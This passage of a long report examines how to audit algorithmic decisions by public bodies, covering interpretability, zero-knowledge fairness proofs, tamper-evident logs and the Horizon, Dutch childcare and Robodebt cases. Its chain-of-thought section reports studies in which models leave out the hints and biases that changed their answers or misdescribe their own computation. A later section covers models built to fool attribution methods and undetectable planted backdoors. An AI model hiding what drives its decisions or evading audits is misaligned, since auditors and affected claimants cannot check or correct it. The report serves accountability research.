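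The same kinds of tools have done better at finding behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) likewise report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that comparing neurons before and after extra training helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. This could help if someone suspected the provider of tampering with the letter writer. For an ordinary disputed letter, editing the prompt and running the model again takes less work and gives a clearer answer.

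Two leading laboratories have also lowered their ambitions for interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team was turning from full reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team now spends more time monitoring models and investigating specific incidents. Investigating incidents is closer to what an appeal needs, but tribunals should not expect a complete account of a large model's computation soon.

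### What a model writes about its own reasons

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the agency used such a model to assess claims, it would get a page of reasons in plain English for each claim. A judge would find these reasons easier to follow than Shapley values, but they are useful only if they include the factors that changed the answer.

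Researchers usually test this with hints:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with a range from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Size made little difference. The type of hint mattered a lot:

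| What the hint told the model | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

A note in a claim file that the agency refused the same person last year resembles the first hint, which models acknowledged least often.

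These rates depend heavily on the definition of acknowledgement. For Young's main measure, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale words, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% on the main measure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on the main measure, almost double its 2025 result. Young attributes the difference largely to more explicit hints and a looser criterion, so the figures don't show that models have become more candid since 2025.

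A model's reasoning often reveals influences that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained words from the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. An agency that uses such a model should therefore log the reasoning as well as the answer, although some providers release only a summary of the reasoning.

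In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which are closer to benefit claims than exam questions with hints are. Their software produced pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex or the formality of the writing. It looked for differences that changed decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, then checked whether the model's reasoning cited them. A factor counted as a hidden bias if at least 70% of the responses where the decision changed did not cite it.

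In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the debts as a decisive problem in one version and said good credit outweighed them in the other. Either explanation would have looked sensible on its own in a court file. All the hidden sex and race biases in the main tests favoured women and minorities, so an auditor looking only for discrimination against those groups could miss them.

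The effects were small, mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points, and the software could not rule out that an edit had also changed something else. To check the method, the researchers gave one model secret biases, and the software found 85% of them.

A model can give a false account of its reasoning without intending to deceive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the kind found in a lookup table. When researchers asked how, it described the school method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also used a language model to help classify 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought. They estimate that 21.7% rest a central claim on the assumption that the written steps accurately describe the model's reasoning. They accept that tests of whether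 a model discloses its use of a hint can overstate the problem, and they still recommend written reasoning for monitoring and communication.

None of these experiments covers the newest models, and the problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A lawyer should still read any chain of thought the agency has, because it may mention a field she can change in a re-run, such as the father's nationality. She should test that field even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

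### When explanations disagree or mislead

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared popular attribution methods and found that they often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most to the same decision. Practitioners mostly chose between them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. In a dispute, the agency has a motive to choose the method that suits it, so it should commit to one method, comparison group and software version before the decisions begin, just as it commits to the threshold.

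A dishonest provider can also build a model to fool attribution methods. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model could base its decisions on race while two widely used methods pointed to harmless inputs. Those methods probe a model with artificial cases that often look unlike real ones, so a model can be built to detect them and treat them differently. Small edits to real, recorded files are harder to distinguish from real cases, which is another reason to prefer counterfactual re-runs in an appeal.

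Mathematical results also limit what an examiner can find out about a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that only the holder of a secret can trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test that runs in a realistic time can distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one by its answers. For some simple kinds of network, even an examiner with the weights and the training data cannot distinguish them.

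No audit of the archived model can therefore guarantee that the provider hasn't left itself a way to get chosen claims approved. Audits can still find ordinary discrimination, because a model that marks down foreign nationals does so on ordinary claims, which auditors can re-run and compare. An agency worried about planted behaviour would do better to train its own scoring model on logged data than to pay for more tests of a model it was given.

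### Should public bodies use only models they can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. Three short rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately.

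The philosopher Alex London took the opposite position the same year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials had shown that it was effective. On this view a public body should ask for evidence that a model is accurate and safe, and may do harm if it gives up accuracy for a readable rule. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or income, and weaker for tasks such as writing letters, which nobody has reduced to a short list of rules.

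Readable models may also help people less than expected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants who used a model to estimate flat prices. People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

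For the benefits agency, Rudin has the better argument about scoring. The agency's inputs are a table of facts, and refusing someone benefits differs from prescribing a drug because the law requires a reason as well as a good average result. The agency should have to try a short points system first and publish how much accuracy it would lose. If the loss is small, the lawyer could read "three or more moves: 4 points" and argue that this is no ground for refusal. A postcode could still stand in for nationality, but everyone would see it on the list. A model that drafts letters can't meet this standard, so the agency should supply the points and reasons for the letter and never let the model add its own.

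### Do machines face a stricter test than officials?

Some philosophers think these demands unfairly hold algorithms to a stricter standard than people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) point out that nobody can inspect an official's brain. Courts accept explanations in terms of what the official believed and wanted to achieve, and the paper argues that algorithms should have to provide the same kind of explanation and no more.

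Psychology gives this argument some support. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly preferred the pair on the far right, and none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. The language models in the hint experiments left the hints out of their explanations, much as the shoppers left out position.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* that some situations justify requiring more transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one good reason at the agency. A prejudiced caseworker affects only the claims she handles, and her colleagues may disagree, but the scoring model applies the same mistake to 20,000 claims a day. An official can also answer questions at a hearing and lose her job for lying, while no such penalty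 can deter a model.

A stricter test is also easier to carry out on a model than on a person. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in people, provided that the law requires their makers to keep the data and the model. The father's lawyer can change one field, such as nationality, and get the model's decision on the altered file in seconds, but she couldn't rerun a caseworker's judgment from last September in the same way.

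Zerilli and colleagues are right that a tribunal doesn't need an account of every neuron in a model, just as it doesn't need a scan of a caseworker's brain. But re-running an archived scoring model takes almost no effort, so a public body that refuses to allow it has little ground to complain that models are held to a higher standard than people. The tribunal should also ask for the caseworker's reasons, as well as an explanation of the model's score, because the human part of the decision deserves scrutiny too.

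## Auditing a system whose data or rules are secret

The father's lawyer could change one field and rerun the childcare model only because she had the archived model. An agency may refuse to give outsiders its model because the claim files contain other people's private data, the provider treats the weights as a trade secret, or people who know the rule may adjust their claims to get past it.

Kroll and colleagues accept all three reasons, and use tax audits and airport searches as examples of rules that may have to stay partly hidden. Agencies can easily overuse the third, that people will game rules they know. There is a case for hiding how much rent counts, because a claimant can misstate her rent. Hiding the role of age or birthplace prevents complaints, but it doesn't prevent fraud, because she can't change either one. The risk of gaming also falls once an agency stops using a model.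 Rotterdam gave journalists a model that it had used until 2021 to pick welfare recipients for investigation. They ran it and found that it gave higher risk scores to women and to people who spoke poor Dutch.

Trade secrecy mostly protects the provider at the claimant's expense. Ifeoma Ajunwa argues in a 2021 article, cited in Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026), that trade secrecy obstructs people trying to show that a hiring system has discriminatory effects.

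### A lottery that outsiders could check

Kroll and colleagues use the US Diversity Visa Lottery to show how to check a secret process. The lottery offers 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department randomly orders applicants within groups, takes winners from the top of each list and then screens them.

The rule is public, but outsiders couldn't check that the department had followed it. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could reproduce a draw. Publishing the applications would have exposed the applicants. Some people suspected that the department favoured those who had helped the United States, and winners risked reprisals at home because of that suspicion. Programming errors and lax management also produced incorrect results in the lottery for 2012.

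Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign, which in slightly simplified form has five steps:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software and another to a secret random number k.
2. It publishes a commitment to each application before the draw.
3. Outsiders then draw a second random number, b, at a public ceremony.
4. The software hashes b, k and each application a together, turns the result H(b, k, a) into a number between 0 and 1, and ranks the applicants by it.
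5. The department publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications and random numbers, gives this ranking.

Suppose four people apply for two visas:

| Applicant | Number from H(b, k, a) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.62 | 3 |
| Bilal | 0.07 | 1 |
| Chen | 0.91 | 4 |
| Dara | 0.33 | 2 |

Bilal and Dara win. An official who wanted Chen to win would have to change k, the software or Chen's application after learning b, and the commitments would expose any of these changes. If someone disputes the result, a court can order the department to open the commitments and replay the draw.

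The early deadline matters for other decisions too. A corrupt tax authority could guess what a particular person's return will contain and write an audit rule that catches it. The authority can't do this if it has to commit to the rule before it knows whom it wants to catch.

The lottery still has a gap, which Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The department could enter people who don't exist. If it added 10,000 fake applications to a million real ones, the fakes would win about

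50,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,010,000 ≈ 495 visas

An official could then give those places to anyone. The proof would still verify, because the software did rank the committed applications. Kroll and colleagues point to research on secure voting for ways to rule out fake entries. Having an outside body count the applications would also help.

### Consistent decisions can still discriminate

The method shows that an authority announced its rules beforehand and applied them consistently, which Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity. They say that procedural regularity doesn't make the rules good policy.

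According to the article, policymakers have to decide what counts as discrimination, and courts should still be able to review decisions afterwards. Legislators should avoid vague wording that leaves programmers to settle the details, because programmers are not accountable to voters and seldom know the policy area, yet their choices affect everyone. The article also suggests giving software an expiry date so that somebody has to reconsider it.

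Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools can't prevent discrimination because its causes often lie outside the code. The benefits agency could prove that it scored all 20,000 claims with the same committed weights. Every proof would verify even if those weights penalised claimants for moving house only because investigators had searched hardest in a district full of temporary housing.

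Kroll and colleagues suggested adding some randomness, for example by hiring a few candidates whom the model rates poorly and seeing how they do. Kim answers that this fails if the supervisors who rate the new staff are biased. Similarly, investigating a random sample of benefit claims would correct for checking one district too heavily, but not for investigators who call the same mistake "fraud" in a foreigner's file and "error" in a citizen's.

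Kim therefore wants audits of actual outcomes, which means collecting data on sex, race or nationality even if the model never uses them. An audit also has to specify its definition of fairness, because the definitions conflict when the groups differ. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
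| Fraudulent claims | 100 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Honest claims flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 25% |

The error rates are equal, but three out of four flags against people in group B are wrong. The agency could truthfully publish a proof of equal treatment even though a claimant in group B could rightly say that the model treats her group worse.

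The two sides also disagreed about whether American law lets an organisation correct a bias it finds. Kroll and colleagues worried that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision, might prevent this. In that case, New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because nearly all those who succeeded were white. Kim reads the ruling as protecting people who had already prepared for and taken the exam, which leaves employers free to change a model for future applicants. In 2013, a federal appeals court took much the same view of a new police exam in Buffalo. Kim has the better reading. The question matters in practice because an organisation that can't correct a bias has little reason to look for one.

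### Secret court orders

A police investigation may fail if the suspect learns about it, so American judges often seal the orders that make technology companies hand over a user's data. Many of these orders stay sealed indefinitely because the court forgets about them. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 such requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a public append-only ledger for these orders:

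1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The police post a commitment to their request to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it gave only what the order covered.

Until the seal expires, the public can see that an order exists and that the later steps match it. Once it expires, anyone can ask the court to open the first commitment. The paper mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 on suspicion of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this system, a forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge.

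Even linking a request to a specific order might reveal too much, so the police can instead prove that their request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders. The researchers built and timed proofs that two commitments contain the same data, such as an email address. Each proof was 287 bytes, plus the commitments it referred to. Making one took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and checking it took at most about a third of a second. That is easily fast enough when the paperwork takes hours or days.

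The system also lets judges publish totals without revealing their own figures to anyone. Suppose one judge has issued 7 orders and another has issued 4. Each splits the figure into random-looking shares and sends one share to each of three courts:

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 52 | −80 | 35 | 7 |
| Second judge | −13 | 60 | −43 | 4 |
| Total | 39 | −20 | −8 | 11 |

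The three courts each publish only their own total, and these totals add up to 11. The actual proposal uses the twelve regional courts of appeals, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one court is honest. In a simulation on a single computer, the courts' part of the work for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges had exceeded a given number of orders was much slower. Large runs took tens of minutes, but courts would need such figures only once or twice a year.

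The ledger can't expose surveillance if the police and a company collude and both post nothing. The paper relies on trial judges to demand the ledger entries when prosecutors present the data as evidence. That works for data used at trial, but much surveillance data never is, particularly in intelligence work. The same objection applies to a military targeting system, where the people who could report a missing record may all work for the same ministry.

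### Secret laws

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, designed a record-keeping system for situations where the rules are secret as well as the case data. An agency commits to its records and to the rules, then proves in zero knowledge that the records comply with the rules, without revealing either to the public. The design also prevents backdating.

This helps detect when a government changes a secret rule to fit something it has already done. But a secret rule that permitted everything would pass every check, and the proofs could then make a bad law look respectable. To prevent this, someone the public has reason to trust, such as a cross-party parliamentary committee, has to read the rule itself and confirm that it matches the commitment.

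### Proving that a learned model is fair

A provider can also use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a secret model meets some test of fairness. The simplest test is statistical parity, which compares how often two groups get a particular result. Suppose that on one day the agency refused 200 of 5,000 foreign nationals and 200 of 15,000 citizens. The gap is

4.0% − 1.3% = 2.7 percentage points

The agency could prove that its committed model gives this gap on the committed claims, without revealing a single claim or weight.

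Early systems could handle only tiny models. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves a different property, individual fairness, which roughly means that similar people get similar results. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, in which the provider commits to a model, proves that it is fair on a set of test cases, and then proves that later decisions came from the same model. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a fairness score from the model's weights and published statistics about the population, without running the model. The figures below come from the *FairZK* paper.

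| System | Number of weights | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof | 130 | Several minutes |
| OATH | 62,000 | About 4 days (estimate) |
| OATH | 42.5 million | 115 days (estimate) |
| FairZK | 47 million | Under 6 minutes |

FairZK is fast, but its score is a poor guide to fairness. The score is an upper limit on the gap between two groups. The largest possible gap is 1, which would mean refusing everyone in one group and nobody in the other, yet every score the paper reports is above 1. For one small network trained on German credit data, the measured gap was 0.087 and the limit was about 2,022.

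Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, but they consider the score a good indication of fairness among models with the same structure and population statistics. Within each such group, fairer models did get lower scores, but models with very different gaps could score almost the same. In a test on income data, networks with gaps of 0.095 and 0.007 scored 57 and 55. Across datasets, a less fair model could even get a lower score. A network with a gap of 0.249 on American reoffending data scored 173, while one with a gap of 0.014 on the German data scored 301. A public body that set a single maximum score for all its models could therefore approve the less fair network and reject the fairer one. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting different structures on one scale by adjusting the score for the number and size of a model's layers, or by comparing it with reference scores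 from public models.

The benefits agency can do better with the slow method that FairZK was meant to replace, which proves every individual prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested that method on a dataset of 45,222 people, and it took 5.4 seconds for a simple weighted-sum model and 40 seconds for a small neural network. The agency's scoring model is probably about that size, so the agency could prove the real gap across a day's 20,000 claims in less than a minute.

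Auditors may also need to ask about the training data. With ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues published in 2024, the provider commits to both the data and the model's weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. The provider can then answer an auditor's question about either and prove that the answer is right. For example, an auditor could ask what share of the old fraud cases came from the district that investigators had searched hardest. ZkAudit has been demonstrated on image classifiers and simple recommendation models, but proofs of training still require too much computation for large models.

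### Twitter's ranking model

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of the code that chooses which posts its users see, but not the weights of the model that scores the posts. A politician who suspected that the company was hiding her posts could therefore read the code but not check how the model scored them.

Within weeks, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues showed that a zero-knowledge proof could verify a run of a model with the published structure, which has about 48 million weights. Twitter could have committed to its real weights and proved, for any two posts, that the same model had scored both. It never did, and the researchers didn't have the real weights, so they could only show that it was possible. Proving a single run took minutes on the hardware of the time, so the method was better suited to checking complaints and random samples than to checking every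 post.

Such a proof about the model would also remain valid if a multiplier were applied to the scores after the model had run. In the most notorious case, the newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000. The commitment therefore has to cover every step from the list of candidate posts to the order on the screen, including any rule about particular accounts.

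### When the auditor sees a different model

An organisation under audit can cheat by showing the auditor a compliant model and using a different one on the public. Volkswagen did something similar with engine software that, as Kroll and colleagues note, was designed to defeat emissions tests.

A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for an agency to show the auditor one model and use another, if the auditor checks both the tested model and the decisions against it. The agency lodges the commitment before the audit, and the auditor confirms that the model under test matches it. Every decision record then refers to the same commitment, and reference runs or proofs show that the decisions came from that model. The auditor also has to make sure that everyone sees the same commitment, since an agency could otherwise keep one model for citizens and another for foreigners, each with its own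 valid proofs.

A single model can behave well on test cases it can recognise, so the auditor should test it on real claims from the log, chosen after the agency has committed to the model. An audit also covers only one version, so if the agency retrains its model every month, an audit from February doesn't apply to the weights in use in March. Automated fairness proofs would be most valuable here, because the agency could produce a new one with every version, while a human audit might take weeks.

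### Personal data in the log

Logs create a privacy problem of their own. The agency might try to solve it by replacing each claimant's identity number with a hash. If the number has nine digits, there are only

10⁹ = 1,000,000,000

possibilities. A laptop that computes 10 million hashes a second can try them all in 100 seconds. It could also store every result in 32 gigabytes and then look up any claimant instantly.

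The solution is a commitment, which includes a random value that engineers call a salt. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* appends a 256-bit salt to the data before hashing with SHA-256. Someone without the salt would have to try about 10⁷⁷ strings for every possible identity number. But the salt must stay secret. If the agency stores it in the log beside the hash, an attacker again needs only 100 seconds per claimant.

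Salts also let the agency delete a record even though nobody can edit the log. If the log holds only the commitment, the agency can destroy the claim file and the salt, which are both stored elsewhere. The commitment stays in the log, so the hashes above it in the Merkle tree still verify, but nobody can connect it to a person. For long documents and backup copies, the agency can encrypt each claimant's file with a separate key and destroy the key. This works only if no copy of the key survives and nobody later breaks the cipher.

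Some commitments hide their contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The best known is the Pedersen commitment, but an agency with a quantum computer could open one to a false value. Salted hashes are better for evidence because they are likely to stay binding longer.

European law allows this approach within limits. In draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises against storing personal data in a ledger if this conflicts with data protection principles. The Board considers a salted hash of personal data to be personal data too, but says that destroying the salt and the original can make what remains anonymous. In September 2025, in a case about a bank's shareholders and creditors, the EU Court of Justice ruled that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who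 has no realistic means of identifying anyone. That should reassure a newspaper or charity that stores log heads as a witness.

An agency could also use deletion to destroy evidence. The GDPR lets an organisation keep data that it needs for legal claims, so the agency can't use a claimant's privacy as an excuse for deleting her file before her appeal. Each deletion should leave a signed entry with a date, a reason and a name. Goldwasser and Park's design includes what they call accountable deletion. The agency could also give each claimant her record and salt with the decision letter, so that she could prove what the log contained even after the agency had deleted its copy.

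### What outsiders can get today

Few public bodies offer any of these proofs, so outsiders depend on registers, regulators and courts.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public register of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. Each entry describes a tool's purpose, its data, its role in decisions and the human oversight. The government made the register mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in it in January 2025. Departments can withhold details for reasons such as security or fraud prevention. The refused claimant would learn from a complete entry that a model had scored her claim, but not what her score was or which version of the model produced it.

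Freedom of information requests sometimes reveal more. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had internally tested a model that flagged requests for advance benefit payments, and had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department released the finding but redacted which groups fared worse, to stop fraudsters gaming the system. This is a weak reason to hide the direction of a bias, since a claimant can't change her age or disability to exploit it.

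Since September 2023, the largest online platforms have had to file a record in a European Commission register each time they remove or restrict a post in the EU, stating the grounds and whether they used automation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in its first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, most of all at X. The records include neither the post nor the model version, so researchers can count removals but can't check whether a particular one was justified.

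Regulators can see more than the public. Under the AI Act, an authority can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and even its source code if other checks have proved insufficient. Entries for policing and migration systems go into a section of the EU's planned database that the public can't read. A legal right to access data doesn't guarantee access in practice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

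Courts can order disclosure, but a case may take years and the disclosure may not be enough to audit the system. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers challenge a secret formula that rated their performance. Their expert had limited access to the formula but could not reproduce the scores. The Dutch government refused to reveal the risk model behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because people might adapt their behaviour. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked.

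The benefits agency could easily improve on all of these by publishing the commitment to its model's weights in its register entry and printing the same value on every decision letter. The claimant would still not know the rule, but her lawyer, a regulator and a judge could each confirm that they were examining the model identified in her letter. A journalist could see from the register how often the agency had changed the model.

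## Reconstructing a disputed decision

The tribunal hears the refused claimant's appeal in May, eight months after the September decision. Her lawyer uses that time to reconstruct what happened. The order of the lawyer's steps matters because each relies on the ones before it. For example, if the lawyer changed the rent and reran the wrong model, she would learn nothing about the refusal.

### The refused claim, step by step

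1. **Preserve the log and check it.** In October the lawyer obtains an order that stops the agency deleting that Monday's log. Its 6 p.m. head matches the ombudsman's copy, so nobody has changed the entries since then.
2. **Look for missing records.** The agency has 19,990 decision records for 20,000 claims. Hers is among them. The missing ten turn out to be refusals that a supervisor typed straight into the payment system, so the log understates how many people the agency refused that day.
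3. **Fix the model version.** The hash in her record matches the weights that the agency deposited with the audit office in February. The deposited settings include the threshold of 0.75.
4. **Repeat the decision.** The archived model gives 0.81 again. The provider repeats the letter, and 297 of its 300 tokens match, which rounding can explain. The inputs are true as well: the rent matches the tenancy agreement, and the moves match the council's letters.
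5. **Vary the inputs.** Without the three moves, which the council had ordered, the score is 2 × 0.18 = 0.36, and the agency would have paid.
6. **Compare similar cases.** The lawyer wants to know how often the model flagged honest people in temporary accommodation. This step fails.
7. **Identify who had authority.** The caseworker approved the letter after 13 seconds. The manager who approved the model had let the waiver for the missing test on people in temporary accommodation expire, so by September the agency was breaking its own rule.
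8. **State what remains uncertain.** The lawyer can't show whether the caseworker had read the file earlier, or whether the model wrongly flags people in temporary accommodation more often than others. Her submission admits both gaps, because the agency would point them out anyway.

The sixth step fails because the lawyer asked for too little in October. The agency switched to a retrained model early that month, so only claims from mid-February to early October could show how the old one behaved. Her order covered a single Monday. The agency deleted the other records on schedule after 180 days, so none were left when she asked for them in April.

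Monday's log includes nine other people whom the council had moved three times. The agency refused four of them, and only one appealed. Nobody can estimate an error rate from these cases. The lawyer loses her discrimination argument, but the expired waiver and the council's role in the moves still give her a strong appeal. Her first request should have covered every decision by the same model.

Investigators of real cases have seldom had records this good.

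### The Post Office Horizon scandal

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 sub-postmasters using Horizon data.

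Fujitsu could have checked those shortfalls against its detailed audit data on what happened at each counter and its separate log of known software errors. The Post Office could request extracts of the audit data, but it often prosecuted without them, and many defendants never saw any. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults.

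The Post Office also insisted for years that nobody could change a branch's accounts from outside. In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Some of these changes could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them. An investigator who trusted the user name in the log could therefore have blamed the wrong person.

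A better audit trail would have made remote changes visible. Each branch could have signed its transactions with a key that Fujitsu didn't hold, and kept its own copy of the daily log head. Defendants would still have needed the log of known errors to find the bugs.

The law made their position worse. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors to prove that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. The barristers' magazine Counsel explains that this proof became difficult to provide as the volume of computer evidence grew. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament agreed two years later. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

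According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for this change. Afterwards it didn't have to prove in court that Horizon was reliable. A defendant can rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that anyone without access to the system is unlikely to be able to get the necessary evidence.

In January 2025, the UK government asked for views on reforming the presumption that computer evidence is reliable, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment to replace it with a scheme for challenging and testing computer evidence. Peers expected the government to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). One complained that this "leaves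 in place the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence.

Nobody in the debate fully answered that question. A reasonable rule would be to presume a record reliable only after the party relying on it has handed over the audit data and the list of known faults.

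### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official manually reviewed the applications with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why the model had given a high score, and so could not have explained it to a parent.

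Parents had little chance of finding out for themselves. In 2019 the authority gave some parents who asked for their files pages that were almost completely blacked out. The data protection regulator had the power to demand answers. Its 2020 report found that in May 2018 the authority was still storing the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. The report led to a €2.75 million fine over the authority's use of nationality.

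If the authority had kept each application's inputs and the model version, a parent's lawyer could have changed the nationality field and rerun the model. That might have exposed the discrimination years earlier. It would not have saved most parents from ruin, because the model was only one cause. Fraud teams also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Parents who lacked proof for a small part of their costs had to repay the entire year's benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the count later rose well above that.

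By 2017 some officials knew that the authority had treated parents unlawfully or unfairly. That year the national ombudsman examined the cases of 232 families and recommended compensation. One of the authority's lawyers gave similar advice in a memo, which became public only in 2020. The families still waited years for their money. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later.

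### Robodebt

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme used no learned model, and its rule was simple enough to check with a calculator. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by a government agency, the scheme covered overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half. The tax office had only the annual total. Averaging spread it over the 26 fortnights of the year:

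13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

She had truthfully declared no income while on benefits. The department now treated her as if she had earned A$500 in each fortnight of that period, and sent her a debt notice.

An investigator could easily have reproduced that debt. The inputs, the rule and the result all matched, and changing the annual income would have changed the debt as expected. The debt was still unlawful, because entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight, not on annual income. Better logs would have proved that the department had applied an unlawful rule consistently, but they would not have fixed Robodebt on their own.

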